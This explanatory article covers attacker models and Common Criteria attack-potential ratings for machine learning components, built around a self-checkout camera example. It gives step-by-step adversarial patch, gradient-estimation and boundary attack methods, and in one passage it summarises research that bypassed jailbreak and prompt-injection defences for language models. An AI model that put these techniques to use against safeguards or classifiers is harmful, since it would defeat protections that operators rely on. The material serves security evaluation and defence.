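# Attacker models and attack-potential ratings for machine learning components

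## What attacker models and attack-potential ratings are

An attacker model describes what a security claim assumes the attacker wants, knows about the product, can access and can change. An attack-potential rating scores the effort an attack requires. Researchers who attack and defend machine learning models mostly use attacker models. The ratings are part of Common Criteria (2022), an international standard under which laboratories test the security of IT products such as operating systems, network devices and smartcards. Both tools exist because no product withstands every attacker, so anyone who calls a product secure has to say which attackers it is secure against.

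Machine learning makes the addition more pressing. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, contrasts the field with cryptography, where formal proofs can establish security under stated conditions. It reports that the machine learning algorithms in wide use have no comparable proofs. Developers adopt most defences because they appear to work in trials, and a trial tests a model only against the attacks that somebody thought to run.

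### Machine learning components and two ways to attack them

A machine learning component is a part of a product whose behaviour comes from a model fitted to data rather than from rules written by a programmer. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs match a set of examples, usually labelled by people. In deployment, the trained model receives new inputs and returns predictions. Attackers can still break into the ordinary software around the component, but the attacks considered here work through the data or the model.

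In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and alters an input so that the model gives a wrong output. Vassilev and colleagues cite a well-known case in which a vision model classifies a slightly altered stop sign as a speed limit sign.

In a poisoning attack, which comes earlier, the attacker changes the training data or the model itself so that the trained model misbehaves. One of the first cases, in 2008, involved spam filters. Two years before that, researchers had poisoned software that generates signatures for detecting computer worms. A spam filter learns from mail, and anyone can send mail, so an attacker can change what the filter blocks by sending messages for it to train on.

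### The checkout camera

Suppose a shop has a camera over its self-service checkout. A neural network, a model built from many layers of simple arithmetic, identifies each item in the picture, and the till charges the matching price. A customer sticks a printed patch on an expensive box of chocolates, and the network identifies the box as a cheap bag of crisps. The pattern looks like coloured noise to a person, but the customer computed it with an optimisation program, which altered the colours step by step until a network gave the answer the customer wanted.

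This is evasion, since only the input changes. A poisoning attack on the same shop would need someone with access to the training pictures, perhaps a contractor who photographs the goods and labels some of the chocolates as crisps.

*ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* is a proposal for an international standard that BSI, the British standards body, put out for comment. One of its examples is an automated cashier attacked with a patch that makes expensive items pass for cheaper ones.

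Suppose the vendor advertises that the camera resists adversarial attacks. Experiments by Na, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, show the problem with this claim. They trained YOLO v5, a widely used object detector, on pictures of 21 kinds of snack, and a second copy on ten kinds of fruit. They computed patches meant to make the detector mistake one product for another. A trial counted as a success if the target item replaced the original in the detector's output. They repeated the experiment for attackers with different levels of access to the detector, using digital images.

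| Attacker in the tests of Na and colleagues | Success, snacks | Success, fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Has the detector itself | about 18% | 21–23% |
| Has no access; prepares the patch on a different detector | about 0.5% | about 1% |
| Has no copy, but queries the detector repeatedly and trains an imitation | 5–6% | 9–10% |
| Uses a patch of random noise | 0.1% | 0.8% |

A customer who prepares a patch at home on a different detector will fail with snacks about 199 times in 200, so the vendor's claim is very nearly true for that customer. A former employee who kept a copy of the model gets the wrong product past the same camera almost one time in five, so the claim is false for that person.

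Some of the querying attacker's gain may come from using a model similar to the target, rather than from the queries. Na and colleagues let this attacker train an imitation from the same YOLO v5 family as the target, while the attacker without access worked on Faster R-CNN, a detector of a different design.

Besides access, the vendor's sentence leaves open the attacker's target and goal. The percentages are averages over all the products that a patch might imitate, but a thief can pick the easiest one. For the most vulnerable fruit, an attacker with the detector succeeded 59% of the time. If the thief only needs the camera to miss the item, a patch prepared without any access hid fruit in up to 56% of cases. Part of that effect is plain obstruction, since a random patch of the same kind hid the fruit in 39% of cases, but the distinction matters little to a shop that loses the sale.

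Na and colleagues also tested their patches on paper, holding the printouts before a webcam on a mock shop shelf for 150 consecutive video frames in each case. The patches made one product register as another in about 10% of frames, for both snacks and fruit, and hid the product in 69% of frames for snacks and 78% for fruit. Whether a 10% success rate helps a thief depends on how the till uses the frames. Such a patch may achieve nothing if the till takes a majority over several seconds of video, but the thief can try again if it acts on a single frame.

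### A description and a score

An attacker model for the former employee might describe someone who wants a chosen expensive item to register as a chosen cheap one. This attacker has a complete copy of the machine learning model and can test patches on it at home without limit. At the checkout, the attacker can put one printed patch on the item but cannot change the lighting, the camera or the software. Vassilev and colleagues similarly sort attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Researchers often label the attacker's knowledge of the model as white-box (full), gray-box (partial) or black-box (little or none).

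An attacker model can be precise and still leave out how hard it is to become that attacker. If the vendor installed a free model from the internet unchanged, anyone with a laptop can download an exact copy. If the vendor trained its own model and stores it encrypted inside the camera, getting a copy may take a specialist, a laboratory and several weeks. The attacker model is the same in both cases, but a shop deciding whether to buy the camera would want to know which one applies.

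An attack-potential rating measures how hard an attack is to carry out. The evaluator adds up points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment the attack requires. A higher total means that fewer people can carry out the attack.

But the total does not show which factors produced it, so someone who sees only the total cannot tell which countermeasures are needed. Suppose an insider leaks the confidential model file and an accomplice uses it to compute the patch in an afternoon. Someone without inside knowledge could instead spend months scanning items, recording how the checkout identifies them and training an imitation of the model. The two attacks could well receive the same score, because the first requires scarce knowledge and the second takes much longer. To prevent the first, the vendor has to guard its files, while the second requires the shop to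 notice who keeps scanning the same box of chocolates.

### Who writes the claim and who tests it

Government bodies from twelve countries contributed to the 2022 version of Common Criteria, which is also published as the international standard ISO/IEC 15408. The current edition of the standard's general part is ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026). According to its foreword, the main changes include revised terminology and corrected mistakes.

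The first step in an evaluation is to choose what to examine, which the standard calls the target of evaluation (TOE). The TOE can be a whole product or part of one. The camera's vendor might choose the entire checkout, or only the neural network and the software that feeds it pictures. Everything outside the TOE is the operational environment, which the evaluation does not test. Common Criteria therefore forbids presenting the evaluation of a part as an evaluation of the whole product.

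The claim appears in a document called the security target, which the developer normally writes for one specific TOE. The security target lists the threats, the conditions the developer assumes, and the security requirements the TOE must meet. A protection profile is the corresponding document for a type of product, and buyers or a technical working group can write it. For example, a retailers' association could publish a protection profile for checkout cameras, and each vendor could then write a security target that conforms to it.

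An evaluator, usually at a specialised laboratory, checks that the security target is consistent and sufficient, then tests the TOE against it. An evaluation authority sets the rules for the laboratories and monitors their work. A certificate may follow, though the standard itself does not cover certification. Finally, the shop, which Common Criteria calls a risk owner, reads the evaluation result and decides whether to rely on the camera.

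The attacker model belongs in the security target, where a threat consists of a threat agent who does something harmful to an asset. The developer can describe the agent by expertise, resources, opportunity and motivation. The standard takes the list of threats as given and does not cover how the developer arrived at it. It treats assumptions about the environment the same way. If the vendor assumes that an assistant watches the checkout and would notice a garish sticker on the chocolates, the evaluator may object that this is unrealistic for a shop, but does not test whether assistants notice stickers. Na and colleagues did not try to disguise their patches as natural images, so protection against attacks like theirs could depend heavily on that assumption.

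Evaluators use the score in AVA_VAN, the family of requirements for vulnerability analysis, which has five levels. The level chosen in the security target determines the attack potential that the TOE must resist. Common Criteria defines attack potential as a measure of the effort needed to exploit a vulnerability, but also uses the term for the amount of effort an attacker can make. Because the term covers both, the evaluator can reach a verdict by comparing the effort an attack requires with the effort the expected attacker can make.

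The evaluator does not have to consider every attack. FMV, the Swedish defence agency that houses the country's certification body, explains in guidance to evaluators that AVA_VAN.2 gives assurance against attackers with Basic attack potential, the lowest of the rated categories. An evaluator at that level does not consider attacks that require Moderate potential or more. The standard calls weaknesses that only a stronger attacker could use residual vulnerabilities, and a product can pass with them. So if the theft of the model file rates well above Basic, the checkout camera could pass at AVA_VAN.2 even though the former employee can still buy chocolates at the price of crisps.

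Common Criteria states that an evaluation result is meaningful only in the context of the properties examined and the methods used, and that buyers should check that the security problem in the security target matches their own. If someone finds a new vulnerability in an evaluated product, the developer may repair the product or rewrite the security target to exclude the vulnerability. In either case, the old result may no longer be valid.

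### The scope statement

A security claim's scope statement sets these limits. It specifies the attackers, conditions and measure of success for which the claim holds. The camera's vendor might replace the slogan with a claim such as "The camera misidentifies a snack as a cheaper one of the customer's choice in fewer than one frame in a hundred, provided that the customer has no copy of the model, has never tried a patch on the camera, and uses one printed patch on the item under normal shop lighting."

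Somebody could test that claim and find it false. The results of Na and colleagues give some reason to expect it would fail. Their average for an attacker without access was about 0.5% for snacks, comfortably under the limit, but it was 1.3% for the three easiest target snacks, and the wording "of the customer's choice" lets the customer choose those three. However, the figures come from digital images, so they cannot settle a claim about printed patches in a shop.

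An attacker model supplies much of the first part of a scope statement, and a rating adds how much effort the claim covers. Together they may be enough for a vendor, a laboratory and a shop to understand the scope of a claim about a machine learning component in the same way, or the claim may need terms that neither contains.

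## What the attacker knows: white-box, gray-box and black-box

The customer who makes a patch at home and the former employee who kept a copy of the model differ mainly in what they know. White-box, gray-box and black-box are the usual labels for this difference, but researchers do not all define them the same way. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the machine learning system, "including the training data, model architecture, and model hyperparameters". The architecture is the network's layers and how they connect. Hyperparameters are settings the developer chooses before training, such as the number of passes through the training pictures.

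### What the NIST labels leave open

Under this definition, the former employee has gray-box knowledge, because they have the model but not the pictures the vendor trained it on. Vassilev and colleagues give this case as an example. Many researchers would call the same person a white-box attacker. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner assume a white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights (the parameters that training adjusts) and the defence, but not the random numbers that some defences draw for each input. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues list the architecture, the weights and "any necessary additional information". Neither paper lists training data, so when a vendor reports a white-box test, readers can't tell from that term alone whether the tester saw the training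 pictures.

Vassilev and colleagues add that their white-box definition covers adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they must beat. But a tester who knows about a defence can still run a standard attack that doesn't use that knowledge.

The black-box label does not specify whether the attacker can submit inputs to the model and see the answers. A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge or none, but "might have query access to the model". Vassilev and colleagues count query access as a capability, like control over the training data, rather than as knowledge. In the snack tests by Na and colleagues, the attacker who queried the detector succeeded about ten times as often as the one with no access, yet both could be called black-box. Queries also add to the attacker's knowledge, and how much they add depends on how many the attacker can make and how detailed the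 answers are.

### Tests that need full knowledge and tests that need none

*Security Testing of AI* (2024), a technical report for testers by the European standards body ETSI, covers 20 techniques for producing misleading inputs. It classifies 12 as requiring full knowledge and 8 as requiring none, with no gray-box category in between.

Full knowledge here mostly means access to the model's gradient. The gradient shows, for every pixel, whether a slightly higher value would raise or lower the model's error, and by how much. One of the simplest techniques shifts every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the error:

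x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

where x is the picture, y its correct label and L the error.

"Zero knowledge" means no view of the internals, but the tester still has to question the model. One technique in this group estimates the gradient by raising and lowering a single pixel by a tiny amount h and comparing the two outputs:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

where eᵢ stands for a change in pixel i alone. It then moves on to another pixel. A tester can also train a surrogate model on the answers to queries, and run any full-knowledge technique on the surrogate.

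ETSI's grouping of attacks by attacker knowledge is not quite consistent. The zero-knowledge group includes a method that computes one pattern to mislead the model on almost any picture. ETSI says this method runs DeepFool at every step, but puts DeepFool in the full-knowledge group. A tester without access to the model would first need a surrogate model to run the method on.

The two-way split helps a laboratory work out which techniques it can run with the material the vendor supplied. But it describes what a technique needs rather than what an attacker has. For example, the former employee can run DeepFool on the copied model as well as the vendor can, with or without the training pictures.

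### Separate items of knowledge

A vendor can avoid these disputes by listing what the attacker knows item by item. For the checkout camera, the list would cover the weights, the architecture, the training pictures with their labels, the training procedure, any defence, and the features, which are the quantities the model bases its decision on. Everybody knows that a plain image classifier's features are pixels. But if the model also uses a reading from a scale under the bagging area, a customer who thinks only about the camera will design a patch that doesn't affect the scale reading.

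In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) proposed a framework built on such a list and named FAIL after its four dimensions. Vassilev and colleagues refer to it for classifying gray-box attacks. Suciu and colleagues give the example of commercial malware detectors, which can combine a published architecture with private training data. Some of a detector's features are easy to guess, such as the system calls a program makes, while others are undisclosed, such as a reputation score. An attacker therefore knows a good deal about some parts of the detector and nothing about others.

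| Dimension | Questions that Suciu and colleagues ask | At the checkout |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Which features could stay secret? Can the attacker get their exact values? | Does the customer know about the scale? |
| Algorithm | Does the attacker know the type of model, the training algorithm, the parameters? | Does the customer know that the network is a YOLO v5, or have its weights? |
| Instances | Does the attacker know all of the training set, or part of it? Is that enough to train a good model? | Has the customer seen the vendor's product pictures? |
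| Leverage | Which features can the attacker modify, and with what side effects? | Can the customer alter the packaging but not the weight? |

Three of the four dimensions describe what the attacker knows, and the fourth, leverage, describes what the attacker can change. Suciu and colleagues keep the terms white-box, gray-box and black-box, but only for degrees of knowledge about the algorithm.

To test how each gap in the attacker's knowledge affects the success of an attack, they attacked a network that classifies handwritten digits. They used an existing evasion attack, which changes the pixels with the most influence on the output, and made 100 attempts in each of 11 settings. The attack succeeded 80% of the time when the attacker had complete knowledge. They then cropped a border three or six pixels wide from the attacker's images, so the attacker had to prepare the attack on incomplete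 images. The attacker's own model still misclassified most of the altered digits, but the target model misclassified few of them. In another setting, the attacker had much but not all of the training set, and the success rate fell to 19%.

An attacker with partial knowledge may build a weaker attack and can also misjudge how well it will work. A patch that works on a laptop at home may do nothing at a shop's checkout, and the attacker would find out only in front of the shop assistant. How much the missing knowledge matters also depends on the attack. Suciu and colleagues designed a poisoning attack that remained effective for a range of attackers with limited knowledge.

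FAIL has no separate dimension for defences. Suciu and colleagues assign each defence to the dimension it affects. For example, they treat a defence that reduces the features in a way the attacker doesn't know as a form of feature secrecy.

### Ordering attackers by what they know

A list of items does not yet determine when one attacker knows more than another. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, supply a rule for attacks on image classifiers. (The abbreviation stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey in security research.)

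They first represent each item of knowledge as an oracle, an imaginary machine that gives the attacker one kind of information. One oracle returns the model's weights. Another returns its architecture, and a less precise one returns several possible architectures, one of which is correct. An oracle for query access returns the model's output for an image and tracks how many queries remain. The set of oracles an attacker can consult describes everything that attacker knows.

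The next step is to compare oracles. Oracle B dominates oracle A, written A ⊏ B, if B's answer gives the attacker what A's would. There are three basic cases:

- If both return sets of possibilities, B dominates when its set lies inside A's, because a shorter list of suspects is more informative.
- If A returns a set and B a single answer, B dominates when its answer belongs to the set. The exact architecture thus dominates a list of possible architectures.
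- If A returns a single answer, B dominates when an efficient program can compute A's answer from B's. An oracle that returns a score for every product dominates one that returns only the name of the top product, since the program just picks the highest score.

When oracles return several items at once, oracle B dominates oracle A if, for every item A returns, B returns an item that dominates it. If neither oracle dominates the other, an attacker with both has a combined oracle that returns both answers.

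Taken literally, the third case is too broad. A program that already contains the vendor's weights could output them regardless of its input, and it would still count as computing the weights from that input. The rule makes sense only if the same program has to work for every model the vendor might have trained.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum sort the oracles into four categories. Model information ranges from the weights down to a list of candidate architectures, and includes query access. Data information may be the training data, other data from the same distribution, or unrelated data. Training information is either the whole training procedure or a fact about it, such as the loss function. Defence information can be the defence with or without its settings, or a list of defences the vendor might be using.

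Each category has a Hasse diagram, which places an oracle above those it dominates and joins them with lines. Some pairs of oracles have no downward path between them because neither dominates the other, so the ordering is partial.

### Two attackers whom no scale can rank

Suppose a photographer who once worked for the camera's vendor kept all the training pictures and knows which network design the vendor used, and a repair technician has copied the model file from a camera.

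| Category | Photographer | Technician |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Architecture | Architecture and weights |
| Data | All training pictures, with labels | None |
| Training | Nothing | Nothing |
| Defence | Nothing | Nothing |

The photographer cannot calculate the weights, because training starts from random numbers and depends on settings that only the vendor knows, and the technician cannot recover thousands of pictures from the model file. The technician therefore knows more about the model and the photographer knows more about the data, but neither knows more about both. Both are gray-box attackers under the NIST definitions.

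The technician is the greater threat to the vendor if the plan is to use a patch tomorrow, because the technician can compute it against the real weights. If the vendor retrains the network every month on the same pictures plus a few new products, the technician's copy of the weights goes out of date, while the photographer can keep training new surrogates.

Giving the photographer and the technician equal scores because neither knows everything the other knows leads to a contradiction. Suppose there is also an apprentice who has the training pictures but does not know the architecture. Neither the apprentice nor the technician knows everything the other knows, so by the same reasoning they should also tie. The photographer and the apprentice would then have the same score, but the photographer knows strictly more than the apprentice and must score higher.

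Any single scale must therefore either rank some attackers above others when neither knows more, or score them as equal and ignore a real difference in what they know. A score can still be useful if it measures something else, such as the effort needed to obtain the knowledge, as in Common Criteria.

Success rates do not provide the missing scale either. One method in the survey by Fenaux and Kerschbaum was tested for two attackers much like the technician and the photographer. The first had only the weights and averaged a 97% success rate. The second had the training data, the training procedure and a list of possible architectures, and averaged 72%, although not on the same networks. But a different method averaged 93% for an attacker with the same three items as the second. The rates depend on the quality of the method and how much it may alter the picture, as well as on the attacker's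 knowledge.

### Transfer attacks and the training procedure

The attacker with the training data was carrying out a transfer attack, which means preparing an input on a surrogate model and then trying it on the real one. The customer with the home-made patch does the same. Fenaux and Kerschbaum gathered 83 papers from 2022 or later on attacks against image classifiers and selected 20 for closer study. They then compared the results the papers reported on two standard image datasets.

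Transfer attacks succeeded more often than their reputation suggests. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the best one succeeded 93% of the time against undefended models, while attackers who had the weights succeeded 96–100% of the time. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the best transfer attack also reached 93%, and the best attack with the weights reached nearly 100%. Both transfer attacks used the original training data and at least part of the training procedure. A CIFAR-10 attack without the training data, or any similar data, reached only 47%, but it was tested on its developers' own network, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum consider the figure unreliable.

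The comparison is rough because the attacks had different limits on how far they could alter a picture, and the success rates include pictures the model would have misclassified anyway. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best transfer attack had an average success rate of 48%, slightly higher than attacks with access to the weights, but the two kinds of attack were tested on different defended models. Against one of the stronger defences, the transfer attack's success rate was 22%.

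Fenaux and Kerschbaum found that most of the transfer attacks whose results they compared use the vendor's training procedure to build the surrogate, but the papers do not state this assumption. Under the NIST definition from Vassilev and colleagues, a black-box attacker has no information about how the vendor trained the model, so these attackers are gray-box, even if the papers call them black-box.

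This is a reason for the camera's vendor to list the training procedure. If the vendor follows a published recipe on a public set of product pictures, an attacker may have most of what a transfer attack needs even if the weights are kept secret.

### Why the defence needs its own entry

None of the 83 papers used any information about a defence, so one of the four categories is empty. Knowledge of the defence varies independently of the other three categories. For example, a vendor may describe the camera's defence in a sales brochure but keep the weights encrypted, and the technician who copied the model file may have missed a filter that runs as a separate program.

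Knowledge of the defence can also decide whether an attack works at all. Suppose the vendor rounds every colour value to one of eight levels before the network sees the picture, to remove fine noise. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value as it was, so the calculated gradient is zero and an attack that follows the gradient cannot make progress. A tester who runs a standard attack without knowing about the rounding will report that the camera withstands it.

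Athalye and colleagues developed a way around such defences. The attacker passes the picture through the rounding step as usual, but calculates the gradient as if that step had returned its input unchanged. If g is the rounding and f the network, the attacker replaces the useless gradient of f(g(x)) with the gradient of f at g(x). Each update is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many updates. Against defences that alter the picture at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

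Athalye and colleagues tried these techniques on nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted in 2018. The defences' designers had claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine depended on missing or misleading gradients, and they defeated six of those completely and one partially. Adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked pictures, fared better. A model trained this way still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under attack, and the researchers found nothing to contradict its designers' claims.

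According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost nobody tested defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third of defence papers did so in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then took 13 defences from leading conferences and bypassed every one with techniques that were already well known, although almost all of these defences had been tested with adaptive attacks. The designers knew their own defences fully, but had often reused an attack built to beat an earlier defence instead of using that knowledge. A claim about adaptive attacks therefore has to describe how the tester adapted the attack as well as what the tester knew.

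The pattern continued with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks (requests phrased to obtain harmful answers) and prompt injections (instructions planted in text that the model reads on a user's behalf). They bypassed all 12, with success rates above 90% for most. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, typically from tests with a fixed collection of old attacks or with general-purpose attacks not tailored to the defence.

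One of the 12 defences was easier to beat when the attacker knew its design. The defence runs the model a second time, replacing the user's request with a request for a summary. If the model takes the same actions again, the defence attributes them to planted instructions and raises an alarm. Nasr and colleagues beat it 76% of the time with an automated search that had no explicit knowledge of how it worked. They then gave the search the defence's paper and code. The search soon produced planted text that told the model to ignore the planted instructions if its task was to summarise, which raised the success rate to 95%.

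Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrate different ideas, and Nasr and colleagues wanted a wide range of techniques, so these figures do not give the share of all defences that would fail. But in both collections the designers' own tests were a poor guide to how well a defence would hold up, so a vendor's assurance that the camera passed its tests deserves suspicion until the vendor describes the attacks.

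### Whether to assume full knowledge

Such results have led many researchers to test every defence against an attacker who knows everything. Nasr and colleagues trace the idea to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Such a test measures how strong the defence is without relying on the attacker's ignorance. Secrets also leak, and a leaked model is harder to replace than a leaked password because the vendor has to train a new model and install it in every shop.

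The partial order gives a further argument. An attacker who knows more can do everything that an attacker who knows less can do, provided their access is otherwise the same. A camera that truly withstands the most knowledgeable attacker therefore withstands all the others, and the vendor does not have to guess which kind it will face.

A component can pass a white-box test and still be vulnerable to attacks that need less knowledge. Athalye and colleagues note that when a defence makes the gradient unreliable, gradient-free attacks often do better than white-box attacks. A tester with full knowledge should therefore also run the methods available to weaker attackers.

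Suciu and colleagues object that overestimating the attacker gives an inaccurate picture of the threat. They point out that most security-critical products use proprietary models that a real attacker may never see. In the checkout camera example, a shop that plans for thieves with a copy of the detector, when nearly all its customers have none, may spend more on guards than it would lose to theft. A vendor also gets no credit in a full-knowledge test for encrypting the model file, although encryption may be what keeps most thieves out. Such a test doesn't help a buyer choose between undefended products either, because attackers with the weights defeated undefended models nearly every time in the survey by Fenaux and Kerschbaum.

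The two sides are partly answering different questions. Nasr and colleagues say they want to learn whether a defence is effective, not how hard it is to break. For the same reason, they assume the attacker has ample computing power, and they do not consider a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors could overcome it in 24 hours. That standard is reasonable for someone proposing a new defence for general use. It is less useful to a shop, because hardly any thief would rent a cluster to avoid paying for a box of chocolates.

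Anyone making a claim about a defence should therefore assume that the attacker has full knowledge. A vendor making a claim about an installed camera can assume less, but should then name each item the attacker lacks and explain what prevents the attacker from obtaining it. Testing with a fully informed attacker, then withholding one item at a time, would show how much each secret contributes to the protection.

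Details of the defence are probably the worst thing to rely on keeping secret. Installers, brochures and patents can all reveal them. In the one case where Nasr and colleagues compared attackers who knew about the defence with attackers who didn't, those who didn't still succeeded three times out of four.

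## What the attacker can learn by querying the model

An attacker who can submit pictures to a model and see the answers needs little prior knowledge. For example, a customer at a checkout may know nothing about the network, but every scan shows how it classifies one picture, and the customer can use that answer to choose the next picture. How much the customer can learn this way depends on the terms of access, so the attacker model has to include them.

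### The terms of query access

Five questions cover most of what matters:

- What does the attacker see after a query? It may be nothing, the name of the top product, scores for the few likeliest products, or a score for every product.
- How many queries can the attacker make? This number is the query budget.
- How quickly can the attacker make them?
- Does the attacker see one answer before choosing the next query?
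- Does anyone record the queries or look for suspicious ones?

Commercial services publish some of the limits on querying, such as price and request rate. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) cites an image filter that cost at least $2.40 per thousand queries, so an attack with a million queries cost about $2,400. Google's image-recognition service accepted 1,800 requests a minute when Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019).

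"Query budget" can also mean the number of computations an attacker runs on a model whose gradients are available, as in *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024). This budget measures computing effort, not access to somebody else's model.

*SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues) classifies 164 attacks on image classifiers published up to 2023. It groups attacks by whether the attacker can query the model before the final attempt and, if so, whether the model returns only a label, the top few scores or all the scores. It also groups them by how closely the attacker's own data match the training data (not at all, partly or fully) and whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model. If the attacker uses a ready-made model from the internet, the match depends on the data used to train that model.

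These distinctions give 24 combinations, and Suya and colleagues found no published attack for 12 of them. They found only one attack designed for the top few scores, although most commercial services return those scores. They found none for an attacker with plenty of data that partly match the training data. A thief who photographs several thousand packets with a phone is probably in that position. The gap shows only that researchers had not worked on the case, so it should not reassure the vendor.

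### Estimating a gradient from scores

The pixel-by-pixel technique that ETSI describes takes two queries for every colour value. For a picture of 299 by 299 pixels with three colours, that makes 536,406 queries for a single gradient. Ilyas and colleagues needed far fewer because they changed all the pixels at once. For a customer who wants chocolates to register as crisps, and who can see the scores, the method works like this:

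1. Generate a pattern of random noise, u, the size of the picture x.
2. Submit the picture with a little of the noise added, then with the same amount subtracted, and note the score for crisps each time.
3. Multiply the noise pattern by the difference between the two scores.
4. Repeat with n patterns and average the results:

g = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

P is the score for crisps and σ sets the strength of the noise. Each pair of queries measures how steeply the score rises in one random direction. Steeper directions get more weight, so the average points roughly along the gradient. The customer then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction given by g, undoes any change that exceeds the permitted limit, and repeats the process. An estimate from 50 queries is crude, but the errors largely cancel out over hundreds of steps.

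Ilyas and colleagues tested three versions on an ImageNet classifier in 2018. Each attack had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label without changing any colour value by more than 5% of its range.

| What the attacker sees | Success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

If the model returns only its top label and that label's score, an attacker who wants a picture of chocolates classified as crisps can't see the score for crisps. The attack therefore starts from a picture of crisps and gradually blends in the chocolates while keeping crisps as the top label. If the model returns only the label, the attacker substitutes for the score by submitting 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture and counting how many are still labelled crisps. These extra copies explain much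 of the increase to 2.7 million queries.

Ilyas and colleagues also used the method to make Google's commercial service label a picture of skiers as a dog, even though the service returned lists of varying length with scores of unclear meaning.

### Walking along the boundary between labels

Hiding the scores looked like a strong protection in 2018, but more efficient label-only methods soon weakened it. The attack by Chen and colleagues uses the boundary between two labels. In the chocolates example, it has four steps:

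1. Mix a photograph of crisps with one of chocolates, and search for the proportion at which the label changes. Halving the interval each time finds it quickly. Keep the mixture that is only just labelled as crisps.
2. Submit many copies of this mixture with a little random noise. Count +1 for each copy labelled as crisps and −1 for each of the others, multiply each noise pattern by its sign, and average them. The result points away from the boundary, into the region of crisps.
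3. Move the picture in that direction, halving the step until the label is crisps.
4. Mix in the chocolates again until the picture is back at the boundary, usually closer to the original than before.

Repeating these steps produces a picture that looks more and more like chocolates but that the model still labels as crisps. The attacker has to return to the boundary each time because, far from it, nearly all the noisy copies get the same label, and averaging them doesn't show which way to change the picture.

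The older Boundary Attack tries random steps and discards the ones that lose the wanted label. Chen and colleagues also use the discarded steps, since a step that loses the label (−1) is as informative as one that keeps it (+1). The table shows their median results on ImageNet, converted to the typical change per colour value on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Queries | Boundary Attack, any wrong label | Chen and colleagues, any wrong label | Chen and colleagues, chosen label |
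|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 6.4 | 47 |
| 5,000 | 21 | 1.5 | 25 |
| 20,000 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 7 |

An attacker needs many more queries to make the model output a chosen label than to make it output any wrong label. The thief's task falls between the two, because the label of any sufficiently cheap product will work.

The number of queries needed kept falling. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports that the original Boundary Attack required over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. In the paper's tests on ImageNet, RayS needed a median of 328 queries to get any wrong label without changing a colour value by more than 8 steps out of 255. The attack by Chen and colleagues needed 3,591 for the same task. RayS shifts every colour value up or down by the same amount and flips the direction in one rectangle at a time, so it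 has far fewer possibilities to search.

### How surrogate models and running time changed the rankings

An attacker can also combine queries with a surrogate model. Suya and colleagues re-examined ODS-RGF, an attack that uses four surrogates to choose promising directions. Its designers had reported that it beat the Square Attack, which changes random squares of the picture and keeps the changes that help. However, the Square Attack had no surrogates in that comparison.

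Suya and colleagues used the same four surrogate models. They prepared each picture on the surrogates, tried it on the target, and used the Square Attack only for the pictures that failed.

| Attack | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack alone | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Surrogates first, then Square Attack | 100% | 117 |

The combination needed about a tenth as many queries as the supposedly best method. A query budget that seems safe against an attacker who starts from nothing may therefore be more than enough for one who has prepared before querying the model.

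More information does not automatically give a better attack, though. Suya and colleagues adapted the Square Attack to use the top label's score, and it mostly did worse than an existing attack that does not use the score. An attacker who sees the score can always ignore it, so the result shows a shortage of good methods for this case and gives the vendor no reason to display scores.

Accounting for running time on the attacker's own computer changed other rankings. Researchers usually compare transfer attacks after a fixed number of optimisation steps, often 40 when the attack aims at a chosen label. By that measure, MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM. But MIDI-FGSM ran nearly twice as fast, and it did better when both ran for 30 minutes. With enough steps, its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%.

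Suya and colleagues found that the pictures fooled the surrogates almost immediately, while success against the target kept rising. A tester who stops once the surrogates are fooled will therefore underestimate the attack. For label-only queries, Suya and colleagues compared RayS with a method that fits a statistical model to all earlier answers before choosing each query. The statistical method did better per query but worse per minute of computing.

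Which of these measures matters depends on what the attacker is short of. A thief who has to go to the shop for each query will let a laptop run overnight to save a few of them, while someone with unlimited access to a camera would rather save computing time.

### Detecting a series of similar queries

A query-based attack usually submits hundreds of small variations on one picture, which hardly any honest customer would do. Some defences therefore store past queries and compare each new one with them. Ali, Azad and colleagues re-tested three such detectors in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. In previously reported results, an attack that had defeated earlier detectors never succeeded against any of the three.

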